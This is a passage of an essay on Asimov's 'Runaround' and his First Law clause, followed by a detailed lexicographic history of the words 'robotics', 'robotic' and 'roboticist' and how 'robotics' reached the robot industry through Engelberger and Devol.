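Asimov gave this explanation long after the event, and nothing in Powell's speech points to Clough. There was also a more practical reason to add the clause, since Powell's plan depends on it completely. The sun is what endangers him, and Speedy is hundreds of yards away. Under Bogert's law, Speedy could have kept circling while Powell died. Asimov could have found the idea in the poem and then built a rescue around it, or he could have needed the rescue and remembered the poem. Either way, the plot of "Runaround" needs the clause as much as it needs the carbon monoxide, so the clause very probably came from Asimov while he was working on the story.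 It was also a substantial addition, because a robot can avoid hurting people by doing nothing, but to keep them from coming to harm it has to keep watching and judging what might happen to them.

### A story about a malfunction

Asimov wrote about the laws' problems from the start. In "Liar!", a single law drives a robot mad. "Runaround", the first story to state all three laws, is about a robot that nearly gets two people killed while trying to follow them.

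Modern readers tend to take this as a warning. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026), by Kristen French, opens with Speedy stumbling around the selenium pool, then turns to current AI, including chatbots linked to psychosis and suicide. French finds it ironic that the laws are so admired when many of Asimov's stories show how hard they are to apply without disaster. She says this is difficult mainly because harm has no universal definition and a robot may struggle to weigh harm to one person against harm to another. She adds that many AI ethicists, taking cues from Asimov, have argued that fixed rules cannot make machines behave ethically.

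These reasons fit "Liar!" much better than "Runaround". Herbie is destroyed by the question of what counts as an injury and by having two people to protect at once. In "Runaround", everyone knows what harm means. French also describes Speedy as caught in a logic loop between conflicting orders, but Speedy has only one order, and it conflicts with his self-protection. He is caught between two pressures that happen to be equal, not in a contradiction he has to reason his way out of. The First Law never fails, and Powell and Donovan get him working again the same day.

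The trouble in "Runaround" starts with a manufacturer that worries about the price of its robot and with Donovan, who doesn't mention that the errand is important. The closest modern proposal in the Nautilus article is a 2009 paper by Robin Murphy and David Woods, who argued that responsibility should lie with the people who design and deploy robots. Powell seems to agree. When he wakes up in the station, Speedy is afraid to come near him, so Powell has Donovan bring the robot over, shakes Speedy's metal hand and says it wasn't the robot's fault.

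## The word "robotics"

Asimov shared the credit for the laws with Campbell, but he seems to have coined the word "robotics" on his own and without realizing it. In his October 1980 essay *The Word I Invented*, he explained that many branches of physics have names ending in "-ics", such as mechanics, dynamics, electrostatics and hydraulics. He added the same ending to "robot" and "took it for granted" that this was the name for the study of robots.

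Asimov also recalled that Campbell had not used the word when stating the laws, at least "as best as I can remember". A forty-year-old memory of what someone didn't say is weak evidence, but Asimov's early vocabulary supports it. In "Strange Playfellow", the magazine version of "Robbie", he described a talking machine whose every "robotical function" came second to speech. He was therefore already forming words from "robot" before Campbell listed the laws, in a story Campbell had rejected.

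Asimov continued to use the "-ics" ending. The 150 quotations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Isaac Asimov* include "subetherics" from 1952 and "gravitics" from 1982, neither of which became the name of a real science.

### Looking it up

At least a dozen years passed before Asimov discovered that "robotics" was missing from the second edition of *Webster's New International Dictionary*. He checked several other dictionaries and didn't find it there either. When the third edition of Webster's came out in 1961, he looked again, and the word was still missing. He concluded that he must have invented it and began to say so.

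These searches proved less than he thought. Lexicographers leave out words that few people use, so a missing entry shows that a word is rare, not that it is unused. The second edition also dated from 1934, seven years before Asimov first published the word. Its omission suggests that "robotics" was not an established term when he was a student, so he had been wrong to assume that it was. The omission in 1961 suggests that the word had still not spread far outside science fiction after twenty years.

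Asimov finally found "robotics" in *The Barnhart Dictionary of New English Since 1963*, published in 1973. The editors illustrated the entry with a passage from one of his own essays, in which he claimed to have invented the word. "That's still just me saying so", he acknowledged in a later essay, though he took some comfort that the editors had not cited anybody earlier. Two years after that essay, he was less modest in the introduction to *The Complete Robot*, writing that few people have coined a useful scientific term and that he had "no intention of letting anyone in the world forget it".

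### Page 53

In both places Asimov said the word first appeared in "Runaround" (March 1942), but he had used it ten months earlier in "Liar!". The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *robotics* comes from that story, on page 53 of the May 1941 *Astounding*, where a character finds it ironic that "three of the greatest experts in robotics in the world" have fallen into the same trap. The word appears in passing, without a definition or quotation marks. Asimov would probably have given readers some help with the word if he had known he was coining it, so this casual use fits his account of having coined it by accident.

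Asimov nearly found the word "robotics" in "Liar!" himself. In his 1980 essay, he quoted the story's "fundamental law" in its 1941 wording, which he had removed from the book version. He must have had the magazine text, or notes taken from it, when he wrote the essay. In the magazine, "robotics" appears in the first column of page 53, one column before the law.

Asimov probably didn't look for the word in "Liar!" because he associated it with the laws, and so with "Runaround". Clarke repeated his date in the 1990s as Asimov's claim, and xirdalium's *robotics*, a blog post, quotes another sentence from "Runaround", about tremendous advances in robotics, as the one where he coined the word. Reference works have mostly corrected the date. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robotics* credits "Liar!", and Merriam-Webster's *robotics* puts the first known use in 1941.

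### How lexicographers date a word

A word's "first known use" is the oldest example that anybody has found. The editors of a historical dictionary collect dated quotations for each word and print the earliest one they have. For most of the history of dictionary-making, people found these quotations by reading books and magazines and copying interesting words onto slips of paper. Now they can also search scanned texts. The recorded date can only become earlier, when someone finds an older example, called an "antedating".

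The science fiction dictionary began with one of these searches. In its *About This Site*, the editor, Jesse Sheidlower, explains that the *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED), where he used to work, had nothing earlier than 1954 for "mutant" in the sense of a freakish being. Its editors knew that the word had to be older. A researcher asked for help in an online discussion group, and a quotation from 1938 soon turned up. The earliest known quotation is now from 1934. The dates of some other words have changed much more. According to Boing Boing's *The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction launches* (2021), the dictionary moved the earliest known use of "thought-controlled" from 1977 back to 1934.

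Sheidlower told the Internet Archive (2021) that he could finish the work because the pandemic kept him at home and because the archive holds scans of almost all the science fiction pulps from the period. He therefore had a good chance of finding any use of "robotics" in an American science fiction magazine before May 1941. He still lists a use from before 1941 among the things the entry needs. One is most likely to turn up in newspapers and technical journals, which are far more numerous than the pulps.

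### "Robotic" and "roboticist"

The adjective "robotic" shows how this can happen. In 2009 Jeff Prucher, an editor for the OED's science fiction project, credited Asimov with "robotic", "robotics" and "roboticist". A column in the magazine GOOD, written around the time the OED revised its robot words in 2010, did the same. Asimov's earliest known use of "robotic" is also in "Liar!", three pages before "robotics". One character accuses another of wanting all the credit for "solving robotic telepathy".

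Fred Shapiro, a researcher who traces quotations, then found the adjective in the headline "La Coste invents robotic opponent", printed in the *Daily Olympian*, a Washington state newspaper, on 10 November 1927. The French tennis champion René Lacoste had built a practice machine, worked by a handle or an electric motor, to prepare for a match against Bill Tilden. The entry for *robotic* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction now opens with this report, which predates Asimov by fourteen years. Writers were using the adverb "robotically" for unemotional, mechanical behaviour by 1924, according to *robot / android* (2025), a word history on the site Wordorigins.

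This doesn't undermine Asimov's claim to the noun. People can talk about a robotic tennis partner without supposing that there is a science of robots, and his explanation of how he formed "robotics" doesn't depend on his having invented "robotic" too. But the newspaper shows that English already had the adjective, which makes the noun look like a smaller step, since many adjectives in "-ic" have a matching noun in "-ics".

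A similar find for "robotics" would affect Asimov's claim differently depending on its source. An example from one of his own earlier stories would only change the date. If a stranger had used the word in an engineering journal in 1935, for example, Asimov would no longer be the first, although he could still have coined it independently, as he described. Nobody has reported a letter or editorial by Campbell that used the word before "Liar!", but one would contradict Asimov's memory and raise the possibility that he had picked the word up in Campbell's office.

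The first use of "roboticist", a person who works on robots, is less settled. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction dates it to 1942, citing Asimov's "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray" in the February *Amazing Stories*, where every reputable "Roboticist" on Earth swears that a missing robot is harmless. But Wiktionary quotes an earlier use in "Strange Playfellow", on page 70 of the September 1940 *Super Science Stories*: "Johnson is an expert Roboticist." Dictionary.com also gives 1940 and credits Asimov.

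The earlier date for "roboticist" is probably right. Wiktionary cites the magazine by issue and page, so its quotation should not come from the revised text of 1950. Sheidlower's dictionary quotes "robotical" from page 75 of the same issue, so Sheidlower may have overlooked "Roboticist" five pages earlier. If the quotation is accurate, Asimov used "roboticist" in print eight months before "robotics", and before his December 1940 conversation with Campbell.

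Prucher's list shows how provisional such credits are. In *Nine words you might think came from science*, he put "robotics" first, as one of the only real sciences to get its name from a science fiction story. The other was "genetic engineering", which he credited to a novel by Jack Williamson. A reader commented that Williamson had said a scientist used the term earlier, and Prucher accepted the correction. His credit for "robotic" has also failed, but the one for "robotics" still stands.

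### Into engineering

According to GOOD, the earliest use of "robotics" outside science fiction that the OED had found by 2010 was in a 1968 announcement of technological advances in the field. The writer put the word in quotation marks and explained it as "the use of robots in the field of industrial automation", evidently not expecting readers to know it twenty-seven years after "Liar!". The date is also consistent with the word's absence from Webster's in 1961 and its inclusion in a dictionary of words new since 1963.

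The word "robotics" appeared outside fiction before the OED's 1968 example. Campbell used it in his 1944 editorial on the German robot bomb, although that was in a science fiction magazine and referred to Asimov's laws. In October 1954, Asimov discussed the Three Laws in an article for *Computers and Automation*, a trade magazine. If he used their full name, people who worked with real computers could have read the word there. The 1968 quotation is different because it describes an existing industry.

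By then the word's meaning had changed. Asimov had used it for the study of thinking machines with positronic brains, but in industry it referred to work on machines that moved parts around a factory. By 1980 Asimov could point to magazines about robot technology with "robotics" in their titles, and in 1982 he mentioned journals and books as well. One of the books was Joseph Engelberger's *Robotics in Practice* (1980), for which Asimov wrote the foreword.

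Engelberger is the best evidence that the stories influenced the industry. He founded Unimation, the first robot company, with the inventor George Devol. In 1954, Devol had applied for a patent on an arm, originally named the "programmed article-handling device", that could store and repeat a series of movements. The two men met at a party in 1956. According to an industry association cited by Smithsonian Magazine, Engelberger, who loved Asimov's fiction, heard about the device and said "Sounds like a robot to me". In 1961 the first of these arms, the Unimate, started work at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, where it handled hot die-cast metal.

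Asimov quoted Engelberger as saying that his interest in robots began in the 1940s, when he was a physics student at Columbia and read the stories of a fellow Columbian. Clarke quotes a different version, in which Engelberger read Asimov's *I, Robot* as a teenager. Engelberger was twenty-five when the book came out in 1950, so this version can't be right as it stands. He may well have read some of the stories in magazines as a teenager and later remembered them by the book's title.

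A report quoted on the blog xirdalium says that Devol, by contrast, "insists he has never read a science fiction book in his life" and had never seen a science fiction film. After his death in 2011, his daughter told Newsday, more mildly, that he had no special love for the genre. Yet *In 1961, the First Robot Arm Punched In*, an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, describes Devol and Engelberger bonding at the party over a shared love of science fiction and chatting about Asimov. Devol's denial may be a little too sweeping, but he and his daughter were better placed to know his tastes, and the enthusiasm for Asimov was probably Engelberger's.

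As far as anyone can tell, Asimov had no influence on Devol, who invented the machine and applied for his patent two years before he met Engelberger. Engelberger, who recognised the machine as a robot and built a business on it, owed Asimov a good deal. Asimov still overstated his influence when he wrote in 1982 that his stories had started "a chain of events that is changing the face of the world". The arm would have existed without him, though perhaps it would have had a duller name and Engelberger would have promoted it less enthusiastically.

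The partnership is also weak evidence about how the word "robotics" entered industry. At the party Engelberger said "robot", which was Čapek's word and had been common in English since the 1920s. His book title shows that a reader of Asimov was using "robotics" by 1980, but the word had been in industrial use since at least 1968, and GOOD does not report where the writer who used it that year had found it. Science fiction readers may have brought it into industry, but an engineer who had never heard of Asimov could also have formed it from "robot" by analogy with "mechanics" and "hydraulics", as Asimov did.
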